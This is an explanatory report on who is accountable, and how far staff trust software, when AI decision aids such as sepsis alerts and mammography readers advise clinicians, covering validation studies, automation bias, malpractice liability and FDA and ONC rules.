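# Accountability and trust when AI advises in the background: medicine, law, education and defence

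## What a background decision aid is, and what accountability and trust mean

A background decision aid is software that gives an alert, score, ranking, flag or draft to a person who formally makes a decision. Doctors, judges, teachers and military officers use such aids, and the people affected by their decisions often do not know it. This raises the questions of who is accountable when the advice is wrong and how much its recipients should rely on it.

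Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in early 2026, describes a case from a few years ago in which an ambulance brought an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure to a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A warning of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, appeared in the hospital's electronic system. Following protocol, the charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly, and objected that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

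In this case the software only displayed a warning. A protocol turned the warning into an order, and the staff argued about the order. The warning could affect the patient's care without anyone telling her about it. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Stanford Health Policy, 2025), by Michelle Mello and colleagues, notes that clinicians do not usually discuss decision-support tools with patients, even though the tools affect treatment. It cites recent surveys in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with a physician who relied on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to know about its use in their care.

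### Five forms of advice

An alert interrupts someone to warn that a condition may be present and needs action now. A score is a number or grade that estimates something about a case, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. A ranking, or list, puts people or objects in order, and whoever works from it starts at the top. A flag marks an item for a closer look, such as a shadow on a lung X-ray or an essay that a machine may have written. A draft is text, such as a court order or a reply to a patient, that lacks only a person's approval. Everyday usage is looser, and Scientific American calls the warning in Henderson both a flag and an alert. One system can produce several of these forms, as when a program recalculates a risk score through the day and sends an alert once the score passes a threshold.

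The form of the aid affects which errors a reviewer can catch. Someone who receives an alert at least knows there is something to check and can look at the patient. With a ranking, nobody may ever examine a person whom the software wrongly placed at the bottom. With a draft, the decision-maker reads an answer before forming their own. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer. It adds that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it, so a clinician who lets software write the notes may recall less about the patient.

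### When advice becomes a decision

A decision aid's output does nothing until a person acts on it, whereas an automated decision takes effect without anyone's agreement. Many arrangements lie in between. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) borrows a ten-level scale from the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision with no human input. Most medical AI is below the highest level. Mello and colleagues confined their framework to tools with human oversight because autonomous AI was rare in health care. By early 2026, however, a pilot project in Utah was using a chatbot to renew prescriptions, and physician associations were objecting to the loss of human oversight.

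In practice, the line between a decision aid and an automated decision depends on what the person does with the advice, though the distinction is clear enough on paper. If a judge has the power to refuse recommendations but signs every one, the result for the defendant is the same as if the software had decided. The hospital in Henderson told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff, but a nurse there was ordered to act on an alert against his own judgment. For this reason, some legal tests depend on how heavily a decision relied on a score, regardless of who signed it.

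People also agree with advice because it is right, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself prove that the human has stopped deciding. To find out, an auditor has to look at what the person did in cases where the aid was wrong.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Scholars use the word "accountability" in many ways. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. The paper takes a common core from the public administration scholar Schillemans. First, one party gives an account of its conduct to another that has a legitimate claim to hear it. The two then debate the account through questions and justifications. Finally, the party that asked reaches a judgment and may impose a sanction. Accountability in this sense is the duty to explain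 a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear consequences if it was wrong.

Cranefield and Oren also cite Fox, who studies transparency in public institutions and argues that merely publishing information is a weak, "opaque" form of transparency. For Fox, an institution that must also answer questions is accountable in a soft sense, and it becomes fully accountable only when someone can punish it or make it compensate those it harmed. By this standard, a hospital that only lists its algorithms on a web page has not made anyone accountable for them.

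Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise. According to Matthias in *The responsibility gap* (2004), the traditional conditions are that the person knows the particular facts surrounding the action and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. Causing an outcome is not enough. Cranefield and Oren quote an example in which a passenger leaves a bus seat empty, which leads to two strangers sitting together and later marrying. Nobody would hold the passenger accountable for the marriage.

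Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty for harm. It can exist without fault. Under strict liability, a person may owe compensation for having done a certain act, however careful they were.

Suppose Hart had obeyed and the woman's lungs had filled with fluid. A court might have ordered the hospital to compensate her, which is liability. Hart and the charge nurse might have had to explain themselves to their superiors or to a licensing board, which is accountability. It is harder to say whether either of them deserved blame, because Hart had seen the catheter but had an order, and the charge nurse was applying a protocol with a patient in danger and little time.

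### The responsibility gap, many hands and the moral crumple zone

For an ordinary machine, Matthias writes, the manufacturer's manual specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes control of the machine and accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do after changing its own settings, and no operator told it to do this. Matthias concludes that there is a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed.

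Another of Matthias's examples, a program that learns to recognise cancer cells in lung biopsies, is closer to the present subject. In a footnote he considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he sets the idea aside because the program was meant for places without an expert. If every machine could have one, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". But hospitals now buy diagnostic software and keep the expert, so a background aid has a person in the role that was empty in his example. His two conditions still apply to that person. Someone who has the authority to reject the software's advice, but lacks the time or information to know when to do so, has control in name only, and the responsibility gap can reopen even when a person signs off on the decision.

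The opposite difficulty arises when too many people could be blamed. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. An aid adds to the number of people involved, since developers train the model, managers buy it, a committee writes the protocol, one nurse passes on the order and another carries it out.

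Thompson does not think this excuses everyone. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it worked for one person it would work for each of the others, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, even if they did not foresee the particular one. This standard fits decision aids well, because a buyer can measure their error rates in advance. A hospital that knows an alarm is usually false, for example, should expect its staff to begin ignoring it.

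Thompson concedes that individual faults, even added together, often fall short of the harm an organisation has done. He proposes appointing people in advance whose duty is to oversee the organisation's design and correct it or recommend changes, so that someone can be held to account after a failure. For a decision aid, that would mean naming someone who answers for the threshold and the protocol, as well as someone who answers for the patient.

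Elish is concerned about what she calls moral crumple zones, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, and this protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which takes the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Thinking the system had too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline.

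Elish does not deny that the operators made things worse. She objects that the story blamed only them and passed over the people who designed the control room and the managers who had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Her evidence comes from accidents and the press coverage of them, so it shows that blame can shift in this way but not how often it does. Still, a nurse at the end of a sepsis protocol is in a similar position to the operators, and has far less say over the design than a plant manager does.

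Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harm from AI produces an abundance of responsible people. He understands responsibility as answerability, meaning that others can properly ask a person to give reasons for what they did. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation and an assurance that he took care, although he does not deserve punishment. Kiener argues that when an autonomous vehicle crashes, its engineers, testers, regulators and users are in the same position as the driver. Each contributed to the crash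 and had a duty to guard against crashes, so each must answer in full. Other people's contributions may affect how strongly someone is obliged to answer, but they do not remove the obligation.

Kiener himself says that this argument is not conclusive, and a defender of the gap can reply that he has changed the subject from blame to explanation. That reply is only partly fair, because Matthias describes responsibility in two senses, as being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs on request and as being a proper target of resentment or praise. Kiener has a good answer to the gap in the first sense but leaves it open in the second. It seems quite possible that nobody deserves blame for a wrong alert while a dozen people owe the patient an explanation. In such cases, there is usually no procedure that makes any of them give one.

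### Trust and reliance

How much people trust an aid is different from how much they use it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It treats reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and circumstances determine whether the person acts on that intention. For example, an operator may trust a system but leave it switched off because starting it takes too much effort. Conversely, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that colleagues have trouble trusting the alerts they receive from a central monitoring team, but hospital policy requires them to evaluate every one.

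A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to what people will do. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

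Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's real capability. It is overtrust when it exceeds that capability and distrust when it falls short. Lee and See also measure the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust separates good systems from bad ones. Someone with poor resolution trusts an aid that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A nurse with highly specific trust might act on a sepsis alert for most patients but doubt it for a patient on dialysis, much as Hart did.

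All this assumes that people can find out how good the system is. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that researchers use "trustworthiness" both for a property of a system and for a person's perception of it. The two can differ greatly if nobody ever tells the nurse which of last month's alerts were right.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for how people use automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the possible benefit. Parasuraman and Riley call it abuse when designers and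 managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who supervise it. Abuse can cause operators to misuse or neglect the automation.

Over-reliance leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following bad advice, as Hart would have done had he given the fluids. An error of omission is missing something because the aid did not flag it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour on an image where the software marked nothing. Both are covered by the term automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, without the checking the case calls for. AHRQ links it particularly to time pressure and heavy workloads, and researchers have since tested for it in randomised trials with doctors.

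### Measuring what a reviewer adds

Suppose that an aid gives the right advice in 90 of 100 cases, and that a reviewer accepts 98% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. Of the ten wrong recommendations, the reviewer rejects two and lets eight through. Of the 90 right ones, the reviewer rejects 2%, or 1.8, and so adds about two new errors. The final count is 9.8 errors in 100 cases. Without any reviewer it would have been 10. (This assumes a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting wrong advice always yields the right answer. With more options the reviewer could swap one mistake for another, and the result would be worse.)

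The general rule is simple. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the aid is right, *r* the share of right advice that the reviewer accepts, and *w* the share of wrong advice that the reviewer accepts. Review reduces errors only if

(1 − *w*) / (1 − *r*) > *p* / (1 − *p*)

The left side is how many times more likely the reviewer is to reject wrong advice than right advice. In the example it is 20% divided by 2%, or 10, and the right side is 9, so review reduces errors only slightly. If the aid improves until it is right in 99 cases out of 100, the right side rises to 99, and the same reviewer increases errors from one per hundred cases to about 2.8. A more accurate aid therefore needs a reviewer who is better at telling wrong advice from right, but AHRQ points out that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially when those systems are highly reliable.

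The example also shows why agreement rates mislead. This reviewer agrees with the aid in 96.2 of 100 cases. A perfect reviewer, paired with an aid that is right 96.2% of the time, would agree just as often and leave no errors. Only someone who knows the true answers can tell the two reviewers apart. The reviewer in the example has their name on all 100 decisions, including the eight in which the mistake began with the software.

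Alarms need a measure of their own, because most of the time the danger they warn of is absent. The positive predictive value is the share of a system's alarms that are true alarms. It depends on the sensitivity (the share of real cases in which the alarm sounds), the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases in which it sounds anyway) and the base rate (how common the condition is):

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

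Among 1,000 patients, of whom 2% have a condition, an alarm with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would sound for 16 of the 20 who have the condition and 98 of the 980 who do not. Only 14% of these 114 alarms would be true, a share known as the positive predictive value. On a ward where 20% of patients have the condition, the same software would produce 160 true alarms and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients, and its positive predictive value would be 67%. A vendor's figure from one hospital may therefore be a poor guide to the software's performance in another.

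The alarm is right far more often when it stays silent, but mostly because so few patients have the condition. On the first ward, 886 patients set off no alarm, and 882 of them (99.5%) are free of the condition. A nurse who assumed that every patient was free of it would already be right 98% of the time. The four patients whom the alarm missed are a fifth of all those who needed help, and a nurse who takes silence as an all-clear will miss them too.

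Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) explain that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value, because dangerous conditions are usually rare, and that operators therefore respond to warnings slowly or not at all. Parasuraman and Riley also name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who ignored the base rate when they traded false alarms against misses. It is hard to call operators irrational for giving little weight to an alarm that is wrong six times out of seven. They have calibrated their trust rather well, but will look negligent the one time in seven that the alarm is right. Mitchell's hospital has a much better alarm, but he says roughly half of its alerts are still false positives, and each one takes a nurse away from patients already known to be at high risk.

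## A sepsis warning score inside hospital records

Sepsis, which the alert in Henderson warned of, damages the patient's organs. It accounts for nearly a million hospital stays a year in the United States, and 12.5% to 15% of these patients die in hospital (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*). Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are less likely to die, so hospitals have a strong reason to want software that searches their records for early signs.

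Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records to many US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, a formula that weights each item of data, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the formula does not fit chance patterns in the data used to build it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) lists demographic details, laboratory and radiology data and medications among the model's inputs. The software recalculated each patient's score on a scale from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

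Each hospital chooses the threshold at which a score alerts a nurse or doctor, and its protocol sets out what they should do next. A lower threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alarms. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found thresholds of 5, 6 and 8 in the studies it pooled.

By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. They had adopted it without any published independent test. The evidence of its accuracy came from Epic's own documents, which were confidential and had not been peer reviewed.

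### The 2021 test and alert fatigue

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues reported what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

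Among other measures, Wong and colleagues calculated the Epic model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model 1. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, which they called substantially worse than its developer had reported. Epic's own figures, from three sites, ranged from 0.76 to 0.83.

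The AUC covers all possible thresholds, but staff get alerts only at the one their hospital has chosen. At Michigan's threshold, the sensitivity was 33% and the specificity (the share of stays without sepsis that set off no alert) was 83%, according to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions. In 1,000 stays, about 70 patients have sepsis. At these rates, the model flags 23 of them and misses 47, and it also flags about 158 of the 930 patients without sepsis. It therefore flags about 18% of all patients, and roughly one in eight of those alerts is correct. The published research reported a positive predictive value of 12%.

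A nurse learns little from this score. An alert raises the probability of sepsis from 7% to about 12%, and no alert lowers it only to just under 6%. The system also scores each patient 96 times a day, so a patient whose score hovers near the threshold can set off the same alert repeatedly unless the hospital suppresses the repeats. Getty and colleagues described people responding slowly, or not at all, to unreliable warnings, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Lowering the threshold to catch some of the 47 missed patients would make alert fatigue worse.

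### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the study, the journalist Kat Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic and the researchers disagreed partly over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

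The timing matters because the first version used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so the score could rise because of a suspicion the doctor already had. A test that counts such scores as successes will make the model look more useful than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this input and the choice of outcome labels among the likely reasons why Epic's results differed from those of outside researchers. Michigan was not an exception. The meta-analysis of Epic's tools found a pooled AUC of 0.65 across three studies with 922,754 patients or stays. Results at individual sites varied widely, from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model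 of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and a hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. The 2026 study tested it in four health systems on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits, with the old version running silently in the background. The new version did better in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare false alarms, the researchers chose a threshold for each health system at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

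| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or send far too many alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

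The percentages in the table count each patient once. Wong and colleagues also counted every score above the threshold. By that count, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours would cut the number of alerts without making them more accurate. The second version's scores are also unreliable in the first hour of care unless a blood count is available. The study had to leave out the patients this affected, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

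Even these results may somewhat overstate how well the score performs. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so it left out any case that nobody treated. The alerts were also live, so an alert could prompt the orders that led to a patient being counted. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not examine whether fewer patients died.

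### TREWS and the effect of a prompt response

The best-known evidence on deaths concerns another program, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. It prompts clinicians to evaluate each alert and record whether they agree that the patient may have sepsis. In Nature Medicine, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged at five hospitals before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjustment for the patients' condition and its severity.

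All of these patients had an alert, and the study compared those whose alerts were confirmed promptly with those whose alerts were confirmed late or never. It did not assign patients at random. A ward where nobody opens an alert for three hours may be short of staff, and its patients may do worse because of that. Doctors may also confirm an alert fastest when the sepsis is obvious and easiest to treat. Statistical adjustment can correct for such differences only as far as the records capture them.

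The result makes it plausible that a correct alert helps when someone acts on it, but estimating how many lives a hospital would save by installing TREWS would take a trial that switched the alerts on for some patients or wards at random. The analysis also included only patients who had sepsis, so it did not measure the burden of false alarms, which could be considerable for Epic's less accurate model.

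### Who could have known

Epic was best placed to know about the first version's weakness, because it knew that antibiotics were an input and that it had tested the model against billing codes. Outsiders could not easily check Epic's work. Fierce Healthcare quotes the Michigan researchers complaining about an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents".

Hospitals could have found out too, because each had a record of its own scores and of the patients who later developed sepsis, which is essentially what the Michigan study used. But turning those records into a validation study takes staff and money, and the 2026 paper says health systems commonly install such tools without one. A hospital had a weak defence under Thompson's standard for foreseeable mistakes before June 2021, and almost none afterwards.

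The nurses and doctors at the bedside knew the least about how well the model worked. They saw false alarms one at a time, could not count the patients the model had missed, and could not change the alert threshold. Yet they were the ones who would have to explain why they had ignored or followed an alert.

Epic responded to its critics first by disputing the study and then by selling a better model. Customers could choose whether to switch. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

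### When the hospital is liable

A patient harmed by a missed or mistaken alert has two main routes to compensation from the hospital. One is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for the negligence of its staff even if it did nothing wrong itself. In an example from Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) in the Milbank Quarterly, an emergency doctor negligently misreads a sepsis algorithm's output, and a court could hold the hospital responsible. Courts may do so even when the doctor is not an employee, because emergency patients choose a hospital but rarely the doctor.

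A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. Hospitals have a duty to provide safe equipment and train staff to use it, and some legal experts would extend this duty to vetting an algorithm before use. A hospital that never tested the model on its own patients, or set a threshold without looking at the false alarms, could face such a claim even if every nurse had followed the protocol. Maliha and colleagues point out that a hospital that avoids algorithms altogether might also be liable for failing to adopt a system that improves care.

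Suing the developer is harder. In many states the patient must show that a workable alternative design existed, and courts have been reluctant to treat software like other products. The few cases have had mixed results. One court dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient could not show how its failure had caused his injuries, while another upheld an award against a developer whose software made a catheter keep burning heart tissue. This uncertainty encourages patients to bring claims against hospitals and clinicians instead. Doctors must themselves apply the standard of care, whatever the software recommends. Contracts can shift the cost again if a developer agrees to reimburse the hospital or the hospital agrees to protect the developer. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so much of this is still reasoning by analogy.

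### When the FDA treats an alert as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence before a medical device goes on sale, whereas liability comes after an injury. Congress has exempted decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with the kind of medical information that clinicians ordinarily discuss, and it must support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

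The current version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, lists software that detects sepsis and sends an alert as an example of a device function. Such software fails the third condition for exemption because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to examine the grounds for an alert, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. The exemption therefore requires that the clinician be able to review those grounds, which is a stricter test than having a human make the final decision.

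The rules were less clear when Epic released its first model. Some predictive tools had an unclear status until FDA guidance in 2022 placed them under device regulation, according to an article reproduced in Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke*. The January 2026 revision eased regulation of less urgent software. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued it without seeking public comment and presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

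Under the new policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The policy can cover a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but the same program remains under the agency's oversight if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Sepsis alerts also remain under oversight. The guidance is not binding, and calling something a device function does not mean that a particular product has passed a review.

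### What developers must disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having a certified system, partly because providers need one to take part in a Medicare incentive programme. An earlier ONC rule, HTI-1, used certification to make developers be more open about their predictive tools. They had to support a set of "source attributes", often called a model card, which described how a tool had been designed and tested. They also had to manage risks and document how they did so.

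These duties end on 28 December 2026, when ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October, removes both the source attributes and the risk-management requirements, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC justified the change partly by citing developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

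ONC is probably right that few nurses read a model card during a shift, but the people who buy the software and set its threshold need one. They may consult it once and then make a choice that affects every patient. A model card could have prompted a hospital to ask how Epic had defined sepsis, though it would not have made Epic's first model more accurate. From 28 December hospitals will depend more on their contracts for such information, and Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their licence and service agreements.

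## AI that reads medical images, and how jurors judge the radiologist

Software that reads scans usually marks a spot on the image, so a radiologist can check its advice by looking there, whereas a nurse given a sepsis score has few clues to what lies behind the number. The scan also stays on file, so if the radiologist misses a tumour, an expert witness can point to it in court years later. AI is more integrated into radiology than into other areas of medicine, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers have studied what radiologists do with its advice and how jurors judge them when a patient sues.

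### How hospitals divide the reading

When AI is the first reader, the radiologist opens a scan that the software has already marked. When AI is the second reader, the radiologist forms a view before seeing the software's output. In triage, the software scores each scan, and the score determines how many people look at the scan, or how soon.

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to triage mammograms and mark suspicious findings, as Lund University explains. Mammograms with a risk score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. About 90% had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

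*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review from September 2026, reports that one radiologist plus AI found no fewer cancers than two radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial. The trial also tested AI as an extra reader whose results the radiologists never saw. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high AI score sent the mammogram to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had judged it normal. This design guards against automation bias because radiologists cannot defer to advice they have not seen, but it does not reduce their reading.

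The choice of workflow affects who can answer for a missed cancer. Two people read each image under double reading, but usually only one does under MASAI's triage, because a software score has ruled out the second. That score depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions on past mammograms from Norway. The older version, which MASAI used, gave 87.1% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10, and the newer one gave 93.5% that score. MASAI's rule would have sent the rest to a single reader, which is about one in eight of those cancers with the older version and one in fifteen with the newer.

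### When the advice is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to bad advice, in an experiment that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

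| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions alone were right in 70% of the 40 cases. With the two columns combined, the inexperienced radiologists were right in about 62% of cases and the very experienced in about 71%. So review by an inexperienced radiologist made the results worse, and review by a very experienced one barely improved them. Sánchez cautions that the 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

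Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment with brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way, but each of these figures is based on only 30 readings.

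Radiologists can also assume that an image is clear because the AI hasn't marked anything. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's help. Here too, the researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

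### What the MASAI trial found

MASAI measured the net effect of a real product by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial's protocol treated an increase of up to 20% as acceptable, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the additional detections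 did not come with more false alarms.

Sensitivity, with interval cancers counted as misses, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. However, finding a cancer that would never have made the woman ill raises this figure as much as finding a dangerous one. AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found later, when treatment might have been harder, and some may have been harmless. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

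These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues, because radiologists can often follow wrong suggestions and still find more cancers overall, provided that wrong suggestions are rare. But a malpractice case begins with one of those wrong suggestions, and a good average does not show a court what the radiologist should have done about that scan.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Relying on AI may also change how well doctors work without it. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). In a trial of 685 patients, software that marks possible growths during the examination raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

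Budzyń and colleagues (2025) instead examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced AI. According to Sánchez, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

That is a large drop in a short time, but it may not be a loss of skill. Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and the patients whom doctors examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those before. Sánchez also mentions seasonal variation, and calls the result an early signal. If later studies confirm it, a hospital could not assume that when the software is down, its doctors will perform as well as they used to.

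### Malpractice law for a doctor who takes advice

A patient who sues for negligence has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. Sánchez notes that malpractice law takes this standard from customary practice, which is a problem while some hospitals use AI and others do not. A doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one.

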